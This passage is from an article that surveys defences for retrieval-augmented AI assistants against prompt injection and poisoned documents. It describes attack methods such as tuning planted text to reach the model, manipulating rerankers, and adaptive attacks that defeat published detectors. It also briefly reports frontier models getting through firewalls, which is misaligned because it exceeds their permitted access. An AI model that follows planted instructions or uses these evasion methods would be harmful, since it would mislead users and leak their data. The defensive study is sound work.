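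An example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows that the second rule also catches honest mistakes. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see them, has written to ask about sales. A reply that draws on both emails may be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own.

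With these rules alone, reading the first ticket would block all later refunds. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind variables, as in the two-model design, and shows the planner everything else. The planner can pass a hidden ticket on unread, have a quarantined model process it, or open it. Once it opens the ticket, the planner's whole context counts as untrusted.

The planner can also restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let the planner act on such an answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. But one bit may be enough for an attacker. If the question is whether a ticket describes a faulty kettle, and a yes triggers a refund, the attacker only has to write a ticket falsely claiming that the kettle is faulty. Yes-or-no answers are therefore safer for sorting tickets than for approving refunds.

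In their AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent. With label checks on, none succeeded against any design. However, the researchers had labelled every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks, whereas a company has no list of the fields attackers will use. The table shows how many tasks each design completed without attacks.

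| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text restores some of the task performance lost to the checks, except in travel. The ordinary agent lost nothing there because many travel tools may run after it has read untrusted text, provided no confidential data leaves. FIDES's planner, however, struggled to handle variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Models have improved a great deal since, so the loss is probably smaller now. Better planning won't help with many of the banking failures, though, because those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

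### Rules written for one request

A company may not want to rebuild its assistant around a new planner. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools instead. Each request from the user gets its own list of rules. If the employee asks about leaking kettles, the list might read:

```
allow search_tickets   when product = "kettle"
allow search_manuals   when product = "kettle"
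(block everything else)
```

Progent blocks a refund request because it matches no rule, and returns an explanation so the assistant can still answer the question. The company can add permanent rules that apply to every request, such as a ban on refunds above 80. A "forbid" rule overrides an "allow" rule in the same list.

A language model writes the first list of rules from the employee's request, before it sees any documents, and can propose changes as the assistant learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new list with the old one. The new list takes effect at once if it permits nothing that the old one blocked; otherwise it needs approval. A ticket that fools the rule-writing model can therefore only prompt a request for broader permissions.

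Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests the software approved every request for wider powers, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depends mainly on how well the rule-writing model resisted the attacks, rather than on the solver's guarantee. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 2.5% when the first list was kept unchanged, and 0% when a person reviewed that list and every widening. Only 6% of the proposed changes widened the agent's powers, so the reviewer had few to check. Narisetty and colleagues also measured a large drop in successful attacks when they ran Progent with a small open model.

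Progent checks a tool call's name and arguments but doesn't track where the arguments came from. If the employee asks the assistant to refund the customer in a ticket, some rule has to permit a refund, and injected text in the ticket can then raise the amount to the rule's limit. Blocked calls are also worth logging. David C recommends this for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and the early attempts may show up in the log.

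*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines rules for each request with a check on where values came from. Before the task starts, a model reads only the user's request and trusted account details. For each sensitive argument, such as a payee or an order number, it decides which sources may supply the value. These can be the request itself, a sender whom the user named and the mail system has authenticated, or the user's own protected records. The assistant can then read anything and change its plan freely. When it makes a sensitive call, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in a source permitted for it.

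If an employee says "refund the order that Priya approved by email", the order number may come from Priya's email. A stranger can sign a ticket "Priya", but the code identifies the sender by the account that sent the text.

ROPE was tested on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks require the agent to replan as it goes. CaMeL completed none of them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and no attack, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of the tasks, ROPE 36.7% and Progent 6.7%. When attacks were added, 49.6% succeeded against the undefended agent and 0.3% against ROPE. Across four models, ROPE completed up to 84% as many tasks as the undefended agent.

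The results depend on the model that sets the rules, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper models loosened the rules too often and let through up to 5.8% of attacks. When the researchers forbade any loosening of the default rules, no attack succeeded with any of the four models tested, but the cheaper ones completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of the tasks.

### When a stranger's text has to decide

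Some tasks require untrusted text to determine the action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must read an email and add a meeting to the calendar if the sender asks for one. They consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this approach.

In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it as the bill instructs. The payee's account number appears only in the bill, and ROPE can't establish who wrote that file, so it rejects the genuine account number as it would a swindler's. In the tests without attacks, 96 tasks failed after ROPE blocked something, and in 83 of them the needed value came only from text that an attacker could have written.

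Defenders can reply that the refusal is correct, because a system that can't tell the two accounts apart has no good reason to pay either. A company can often move the deciding fact into a record that strangers can't write. The electricity user could register the utility as a payee once. The kettle company could issue refunds only when its warehouse scans a returned kettle, so a ticket would start the process but not trigger the refund. This takes staff time, and a customer with a genuine complaint waits longer for the money. Where no such record exists, the remaining option is to ask a person.

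### The person who clicks "approve"

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate how much label checks limit agents. These comparisons count a protected agent's task as failed if a rule blocks a step, but let the undefended agent act freely. Real products such as GitHub Copilot already ask a person before consequential actions, so it would be fairer to compare how many approvals each design needs.

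With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Label checks cut this to 32.4, because the agent had to ask only when an action broke a rule, and FIDES cut it to 18.8. Without any approvals, the three designs completed 24.3%, 35.5% and 50.1% of the tasks, respectively. Prudentia, the researchers' own version of FIDES, tells the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% without approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals against 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

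Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of each action. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once and the assistant does all ten. This saves nine interruptions but makes each approval riskier. An employee who endorses the stranger's ticket without reading the paragraph about the refund removes the protection for everything that follows.

In August 2026 Willison discussed an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding assistant, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. Anthropic said its automatic mode, which spares the user these prompts, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Willison agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to click, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's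 claims about prompt injection. He also said he had become keener to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is close to the privilege-drop rule. His reason was that frontier models had succeeded in finding ways through firewalls when they thought their instructions came from a credible source.

In their AgentDojo tests of label checks, Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeds, partly because they assume a person would stop any harmful request that reaches them. The experiment weakens that assumption, since most such requests would go through if reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers. Fewer prompts might make people more careful, but counting prompts can't show whether they do. Better prompts might also help. Microsoft proposes showing where the untrusted data came from and who would newly gain access to it. For the stranger's refund, the employee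 would see "this request follows a ticket from the public web form", which is more useful than "issue refund?".

### Labels in working products

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* introduced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its worked example, which resembles the kettle ticket, an assistant reads a public bug report that tells it to post a secret file as a reply. The assistant can open the file, but doing so marks its context as private, and the framework then blocks the public reply or asks a person to approve it.

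GitHub's command-line coding assistant has a similar feature behind an experimental switch, although Microsoft says it doesn't yet cover every tool. GitHub's server for connecting agents to code repositories can label the text it returns as untrusted if it comes from a public repository and trusted if it comes from a private one. An outsider's words therefore count as trusted once an employee copies them into a private repository.

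All these systems depend on someone attaching the right label at the start. Agent Framework treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the kettle company connects its ticket search and forgets the label, the assistant can issue refunds on a stranger's instructions while the developers believe they are protected. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would treat unlabelled sources as untrusted, and has asked developers for their views. That default seems better for a support desk, because a forgotten label would then block a refund and someone would notice. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified how labels are assigned.

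Labels can also spread too far. Once untrusted text enters an Agent Framework session, the rest of the session stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. If an employee asks about leaks in the morning and tries to issue a refund in the same chat that afternoon, the system would block the refund, so the company should start a new session for each task.

### Leaks through the order of events

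Rules on tool calls can stop the assistant from sending a customer's phone number to a stranger, but an observer may still learn private information from which calls it makes. For example, if the assistant looks up a public delivery page only when a customer's account is overdue, anyone monitoring requests to that page can learn whether the account is overdue, even though no message contains that fact.

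According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this kind against their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy for FIDES, which covers data the agent sends directly but not what an observer infers from the order of tool calls, their timing or the size of network packets. Closing those channels would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive and point out that web browsers accept the same trade-off. For the kettle company, a leak of a few bits per session matters far less than a direct copy of the customer list. A hospital might weigh it differently, since a single bit can reveal a diagnosis.

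### A wrong answer needs no permission

The privilege-drop rule limits actions, and an answer to the user usually doesn't count as one. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't handle attacks on an agent's text output, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers also exclude them. When Ma and colleagues tested ROPE, 51 attacks succeeded across all models and both benchmarks. In 23 of them, the only harm was in the reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the planted text promoted. Another 21 sent harmful content to a destination that ROPE rightly allowed, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague whom the user had named. Output checks that control links could stop some of the second group but not the hotel recommendation.

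False statements get around the privilege limits by misleading the employee. If the ticket falsely claims a five-year warranty and the assistant repeats it, the employee may issue the refund personally. The payment program then receives a request from an authorized person, and no label connects that request to the ticket. Requiring the assistant to show the source of each claim would give a careful employee a chance to notice that the warranty claim came from the ticket, but it relies on the same attention that Anthropic's testers lacked.

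Many retrieval-augmented systems only answer questions and have no privileged tools. Microsoft advises developers not to use FIDES in an agent whose worst failure is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action.

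## Does a planted document reach the model?

If search almost never returned planted text, the kettle company could leave its ticket form connected to the knowledge base and spend little on vetting writers. But every source that strangers can write to needs a control if they can get a document to the model whenever they like.

A planted document has to pass several stages to do harm, so its chance of success is a product:

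P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(kept | retrieved) × P(effective | kept)

The first factor is the chance that search returns the planted text. The second is the chance that the reranker then keeps it, and the third is the chance that the model does what the attacker wants after reading it. Many published attack success rates measure only the third factor, because the experimenters put the planted text directly into the prompt.

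### Five texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested the attack from planted passage to final answer on three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They chose 100 factual questions for each collection, picked a false answer to each question, and planted five short passages supporting it. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections.

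Their attacker could not see the knowledge base or query the model, but knew the exact wording of each question. The attacker put that wording at the start of every planted passage, so these passages ranked very high. The system used vector search alone, with no reranker, and gave the model the top five passages. Since the attacker had also planted five, between 89% and 100% of the passages it received were planted. When the system retrieved more than five passages, genuine ones entered the prompt and the attack succeeded less often.

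Two further tests relaxed the assumption about wording. When users rephrased the question, the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. When the planted passages left out the question and only stated the falsehood, as the ticket with the false warranty period does, they still filled 36% to 99% of the five places, depending on the collection, and the model gave the false answer to 57% to 100% of questions.

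Later attacks need only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to a single text per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models and found success rates from 25% to 99% overall, and from 29% to 91% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One planted passage among five can therefore be enough, but the DenialRAG test also assumed that the attacker knew the exact question and that the system had no reranker.

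### Instructions are harder to retrieve than false statements

Similarity search is less likely to return an order to send out the customer list than a false statement about the kettle's warranty, because the false statement resembles a question about the warranty. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this on 11 search benchmarks holding between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per benchmark, they planted one document that told the model to answer "yes" to any question. The search never ranked the planted document among the top five results.

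They then added a few automatically chosen tokens solely to move the document's vector closer to the question's. This required ordinary paid access to the embedding model and no knowledge of the other documents. With five to ten added tokens, search returned the planted document for nearly every question on seven of the benchmarks. On two harder ones, about 15 tokens brought the rate above 80%. All eight embedding models they tried were vulnerable, and preparing a document cost as little as $0.21 per target question.

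The attack's success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the question, because the planted document had to match it more closely. The size of the collection made no visible difference. On the MS MARCO benchmark, the fifth-best document's similarity to the question averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. A question that several genuine documents answer well is therefore harder to attack than one the knowledge base barely covers.

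Chang and colleagues also planted a single email in a real archive from the energy company Enron and asked ten ordinary questions about the archive, five times each. In a system where several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the email led to the theft of the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in 80% of trials. With a single GPT-4o agent that could also run code, the figure was 2% to 4%, even though search returned the email every time. The researchers suspect that the agent that ran the code in the shared system received it from another agent and never saw the email. The 80% figure therefore depends heavily on how that system divided its work.

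### Edited product listings and a reranker

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven published attacks on a pipeline with a reranker. In the test, a seller edits a product listing to get an AI shopping assistant to recommend it. The system retrieved ten products from an Amazon search collection. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reranked them, kept five, and then recommended three.

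The researchers used 200 shopping queries with keyword search and 200 with vector search. For each query, they edited the listing originally ranked tenth, rebuilt the index, and ran the search again. The table averages the results of the two search methods. Its last column shows how often the attack succeeded when the researchers guaranteed the edited listing a place in the top ten.

| Attack | Retrieved | Kept by reranker | Recommended | Recommended with retrieval guaranteed |
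|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to prefer this product | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| Text refined by a language model (CORE-Reason) | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| Text refined by a language model (CORE-Review) | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| Text refined by a language model (TAP) | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Tokens chosen using the model's internal gradients (average of three attacks) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

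About a fifth of the edited listings dropped out of the search results, but the share varied widely by attack. The fixed instruction worked well on the reranker, but it diluted the words that had matched the shopping query, so four in ten of those listings dropped out. The gradient-based attacks failed almost completely even with retrieval guaranteed, so search explains little of their failure. CORE-Reason did slightly better when search had to find the listing, because its text tended to repeat the shopper's query.

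The reranker often helped the attacker. With retrieval guaranteed, adding it raised the average attack success rate by 16.5 points, and passing on only five products instead of ten lowered the rate by 4.6 points. This reranker was a general language model, so it could follow instructions in the listings it was ranking. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which text inside a document makes a language model rank that document higher.

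### Why the results differ

Chang and colleagues tuned their text against the embedding model so that search would retrieve it. Yin and colleagues tested attacks from earlier research that fed the edited listing straight to the final model, so none was designed to get past search. Their results show how those attacks perform in a fuller pipeline, but probably understate what an attacker who plans for search could do.

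The starting points also differed. An edited listing already matches the query, but one in tenth place out of ten drops out if the edit weakens the match even slightly. About 80% of edited listings stayed in the results when they started in tenth place, and 88.5% did when they started in sixth. A new document has no existing ranking, and its author can choose every word. The stranger's ticket is a new document, but most of it is an ordinary complaint about a leaking kettle, so it would match the employee's question without any tuning. The finding that search never returned an ordinary planted instruction therefore does little to show that the kettle company is safe.

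Chang and colleagues tested their attack without a reranker and say that one might weaken it. Nie and colleagues measured how chunking and reranking affect older attacks. The version of the PoisonedRAG attack they tested succeeded 88% of the time against GPT-4o on one set of questions when the system only retrieved and answered, and 13% once it also chunked and reranked. When documents were cut into chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk kept a median of 32% of the planted document's original similarity to the question. But when the researchers tuned planted text to survive chunking and reranking as well as search, it succeeded 92% of the time.

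A reranker made much less difference in *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model to write short planted passages that still work when chunking splits them or users rephrase the question. Adding a reranker lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 78%. The researchers explain that changing the order of the retrieved passages barely changed the answer, which suggests that their reranker mostly reordered passages and discarded few. A reranker can filter out planted text only if it discards some of the retrieved passages.

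The type of reranker also matters. Nie and colleagues used models trained only to score how well a passage answers a question, so an instruction in the passage is less likely to influence them than Qwen3-8B. For the kettle company, a scoring model is the safer choice against planted instructions. Neither type would reliably remove the false five-year warranty, because a reranker is supposed to prefer passages that answer the question directly.

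### Adding keyword search

Vector search can match a passage that shares no words with the question. Keyword search rewards exact word matches, with rare words counting for more, so tokens chosen to shift a vector may do nothing for it. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined the two in a hybrid search:

score = α*v* + (1 − α)*b*

Here *v* is a document's vector similarity to the question and *b* is its keyword score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for that question. α sets the weight of *v* relative to *b*, and at α = 1 only *v* counts.

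Thornton planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site. One document in each pair looked mostly harmless and the other carried the harmful advice. The attack could work only if search returned both in the top five results. Vector search did so for 19 of 50 pairs (38%). Hybrid search did so for none, at α values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

Thornton then tuned the documents for both kinds of search at once, and hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 trials at each setting. Thornton counts the attack as successful only if the planted documents also stay out of the results for most unrelated questions, so its overall success rate was 20% to 44%. By that measure, the original attack succeeded only 6% of the time, even against vector search alone. However, Thornton ran the tuned attack on a sample of only 2,000 posts, where the planted documents had fewer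 genuine ones to beat.

In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia passages, hybrid search returned both planted documents in all 25 trials, as vector search had, even though the documents were tuned only for vectors. Thornton counted these as failed attacks because the documents also appeared for more than nine in ten harmless questions, which would make them easy to notice. However, they would be in almost every prompt until someone noticed them.

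The last test used 156,777 documents from a network security company, with vector search and only three attack scenarios. Search returned none of the planted documents written for a different collection. When Thornton tuned them with the embedding model that the company's collection used, search ranked them first or second in all three trials.

These samples are small. At 95% confidence, 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and 3 out of 3 with a rate as low as 29%. Thornton also did not measure how hybrid search affects the quality of ordinary results. Still, hybrid search is easy to add and, at least in some collections, stops an attacker who has tuned a document only for vector search.

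Keeping the embedding model secret is a weaker protection. In tests by Chang and colleagues, text tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, but text tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across all the models they tried. Hu and colleagues tuned their passages on three embedding models at once, and search systems not used in the tuning, including a keyword engine and a hybrid one, returned those passages almost every time.

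### A test for one company's knowledge base

The kettle company can't learn from these experiments how exposed it is, because that depends on its own documents, questions and settings. It could find out by planting harmless text in a copy of its system. Each planted document would contain an invented word that appears nowhere else, so that a program can trace it through search, reranking and prompt assembly. The testers should submit tickets through the real web form, since the form may shorten or clean up what people type. They should take employees' questions word for word from the assistant's logs.

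Four kinds of planted document would separate the explanations for the conflicting results.

| Planted document | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A ticket unrelated to the question | Whether search returns text that has no connection to the topic |
| An ordinary complaint about the right product | How far a stranger gets without any special preparation |
| The same complaint, tuned by the testers for the company's own search and reranker | How far a well-prepared attacker gets |
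| A genuine wiki page with a sentence added | How far someone with editing rights gets |

For each question, the testers would record whether the planted text was among the search results, whether the reranker kept it, and whether the final answer used it. Recording these separately shows which part of the system blocks the planted text. If the reranker removes most of it, for example, the company should repeat the test before replacing the reranker. The company should also retest when it changes the chunk size or embedding model. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, tuned text succeeded about 80% of the time with 128-character chunks and about 90% or more with 512-character ones.

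The test needs far more questions than Thornton's three scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that a planted document reaches the model less than 1% of the time, the company would need to test about 370 questions without it happening once. Before planting anything, the company could also measure how closely the fifth-best genuine document matches each logged question. The testers should start with the questions that score low, because the knowledge base covers those poorly.

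The results would probably differ between the assistant's two main jobs. When an employee asks whether other customers have reported leaks, the search is meant to find complaints like the stranger's, so the company needs later controls for these questions whatever the test shows. When an employee asks about the warranty, the ticket competes with the manual, the wiki and the price list. If tuned tickets still reach the prompt, the company should leave tickets out of warranty searches. If they don't, the separate store is less urgent, but the company would have to keep testing that tuned tickets stay out of the prompt.

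## Do the measured protections hold against an attacker who knows them?

The kettle company can't keep every well-prepared ticket out of the prompt, so it depends on controls that act afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested those controls against fixed collections of attacks, many of them older than the defence. An adaptive attacker could find out how the assistant is protected and reword the ticket until one version works. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured protection would remain against such an attacker and which kinds of control would hold up best.

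### The case for stacking partial controls

None of the controls described so far stops every attack, but an attack that meets several controls has to get past all of them. In July 2025 Microsoft explained how it applies this idea to its own assistants. Spotlighting and carefully written standing instructions make injections less likely to work. A classifier called Prompt Shields, trained on known attacks in several languages, looks for injections. Other controls limit the damage if an injection gets past these defences. Companies can stop Copilot from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels, ordinary code prevents known ways of leaking data, and some actions need the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

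Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where it can use them. However, it describes deterministic detection of injections as an open research problem, so it uses model-based controls to detect them and deterministic controls to contain the ones that are missed. It gives no attack success rates for the combination.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their three layers in every possible combination. One layer screens the user's question, another tags and scans retrieved text, and the third checks the answer.

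| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Question screen | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Tags and chunk scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer checks | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Question screen, tags and chunk scan | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Question screen, answer checks | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Tags and chunk scan, answer checks | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

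Every added layer lowered the attack success rate, and all three together halved the rate of the best pair. The question screen alone leaves 62% of the successful attacks (44.2 out of 71.4), the tags and chunk scan leave 73%, and the answer checks leave 54%. If the layers worked independently, the combined success rate would be 71.4% multiplied by all three shares, or about 17%. The measured rate was lower, at 11.3%. In the table from Ahmed and colleagues, the three separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points, while the full system achieved 60.1, which is inconsistent with their claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones.

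The mix of test attacks probably explains much of the advantage over 17%. Of the 284 attacks, 184 arrived in the user's question and 100 in retrieved documents. The question screen can catch only attacks in questions, and the chunk scan can catch only attacks in documents. The stranger's ticket always arrives through retrieval, so the kettle company would effectively have two layers against it. Eight of the 32 attacks that got past the whole system were hints in retrieved documents, phrased as suggestions with no explicit command, so at least 8 of the 100 attacks in documents succeeded.

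The false-alarm rate of 4.8% also looks too good. The question screen alone blocks 5.1% of harmless questions, and no later layer can unblock them. That gap is less than one question among the 224 in the test, but the drop from 7.4% without the question screen to 4.8% with it is harder to explain. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the tags leave fewer injections to set off the answer checks, but this can't be the reason because harmless questions contain no injections. A company that wants all three layers should plan for a rate of about 7%.

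The test was also limited to GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or earlier. The attacks were fixed, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew their pattern list and thresholds could write text that evades them. GPT-4o reworded each collected attack twice to enlarge the collection. If versions of the same attack fell into both the training and the test examples, the question screen was tested on attacks very similar to ones it was trained on. The paper's listed sources add up to 2,240 attacks, but its data table contains 2,840, and the difference is unexplained.

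An earlier study, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025), reached a similar figure. It combined a filter on retrieved text, a structured prompt and a check on the answer, and cut attack success from 73.2% to 8.7% across seven models from 2023. It also used fixed attacks, graded by sophistication. The filter removed 78% of the crudest attacks but only 42% of the most advanced.

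### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences. For each one, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat it. Some methods were automated, and used a program that proposed texts, scored the results and improved on the best. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

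Two of the twelve defences address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants forbidden content from the model. Both failed at least 96% of the time. The other ten address prompt injection, and several appeared earlier as examples of marking and training.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
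| Prompt wording | Repeating the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI, Prompt-Guard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | DataSentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden test | MELON | 95% |

The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and repeated requests, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. Human contestants found 265 working attacks against spotlighting and 178 against repeated requests. On a subset of scenarios that both tried, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

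The two defences in the last rows depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. DataSentinel gives a detector model the suspect text along with a small task involving a secret word, and treats the text as malicious if the model fails the task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since the user's request can't have caused them. An automated search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% of the time with knowledge of its design, so secrecy gave MELON fairly little protection.

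These figures count scenarios in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, after many failures, so they don't predict that nine in ten malicious tickets sent to the kettle company will work. The benchmarks also varied between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than its rivals. The automated search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a stranger who files a ticket may never learn what the assistant did with it and would have to practise on a copy of the system. That is easy if the company uses an openly available detector and model, and much harder if it has built its own.

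Nasr and colleagues still see a use for detectors, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most people who write hostile tickets may well be unsophisticated. But the experiment shows that we can't infer 1% in use from 1% on a benchmark.

### Better models, better attackers

These results are from 2025, and models have improved since. Google DeepMind studied the question again in November 2026 with current models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that leading models now do well on the older fixed benchmarks, and that attacks collected in a large public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Taken alone, those results could suggest that the problem is nearly solved.

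The researchers then built a stronger attacker from 16 copies of a language model, which worked in teams of two and shared notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the copies had a total of 320 tries to make an agent call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the agent was booking a tutoring session and the attacker tried to make it log a health reading. The researchers chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass by recognising danger, but had to ignore the instruction because of where it came from.

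The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attacks in 66% of scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted in 1% each. This difference matters to a company choosing the model behind its assistant, and general ability doesn't predict it, since the open-weight models do well on ordinary benchmarks.

The attacker's ability mattered as much as the defender's. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario when older Gemini Flash models played the attacker, but in only 87% of the same scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself. A tester who used only the older models would have reported a perfect score.

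Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs around its models, so these results are for the models alone. In a smaller comparison on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left those defences on. Their attacker, this time built on GLM-5.3, succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios in 25 tries, and an older public attack tool succeeded in 2. The surrounding defences may not explain the low number, because the attacker had far fewer tries in this comparison and its goals were openly malicious.

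Few designers of defences put them through comparable testing. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for RAG systems, including work on privacy and copyright. The defence improved protection in 108 of them, had mixed results in nine and made things worse in one. Only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies. The reviewers judged the adaptive testing adequate in 48 studies, and the independence of the evaluation adequate in only one, because researchers nearly always test their own defence. Adaptive testing was adequate in about half of the 47 studies on poisoning and injection, a somewhat higher share than in the rest.

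Even a careful adaptive test can be too small or too narrow. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports on 420 fixed cases but only 40 adaptive ones, though the researchers ran six kinds of attack on those 40. If no attack succeeded in 40 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 9%, compared with 0.9% for 420 cases. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that cuts suspicious passages out of a document, and tests it with an attack written to evade its filter. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones, so a company with long product manuals would need the higher figure.

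### Why layers that share a weakness do not multiply

Supporters of stacking controls can accept that an adaptive attacker can beat each layer alone and still expect several layers together to hold. Suppose the kettle company uses three controls that depend on a model's judgement: a scanner on retrieved chunks, an assistant trained to ignore instructions in documents, and a second model that judges the answer. In tests, each lets through 20% of attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks would pass all three.

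The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(all three fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails) × P(C fails | A and B fail)

Suppose the tickets that get past the scanner do so because they read like routine company procedure, and that tickets written this way also get past each of the other two controls 80% of the time. The chance of a ticket getting past all three is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%, sixteen times the first estimate, even though each control on its own is as effective as before.

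An adaptive attacker weakens the protection further, because they don't pick wordings at random from a test set. If 128 wordings in every 1,000 pass all three controls, the attacker needs to find only one and can then reuse it. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors with a model. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful and no plain attempt to override the user, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of innocent text.

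Combining defences can nevertheless make an attack take much longer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in the standing instructions of an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking model sent it ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies. They tested five defences that depended at least partly on a model's judgement. Used alone, each eventually allowed a near-total leak, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. With all five combined, 23 of 5,000 messages leaked scraps of the instructions or the assistant's name, but none leaked a secret.

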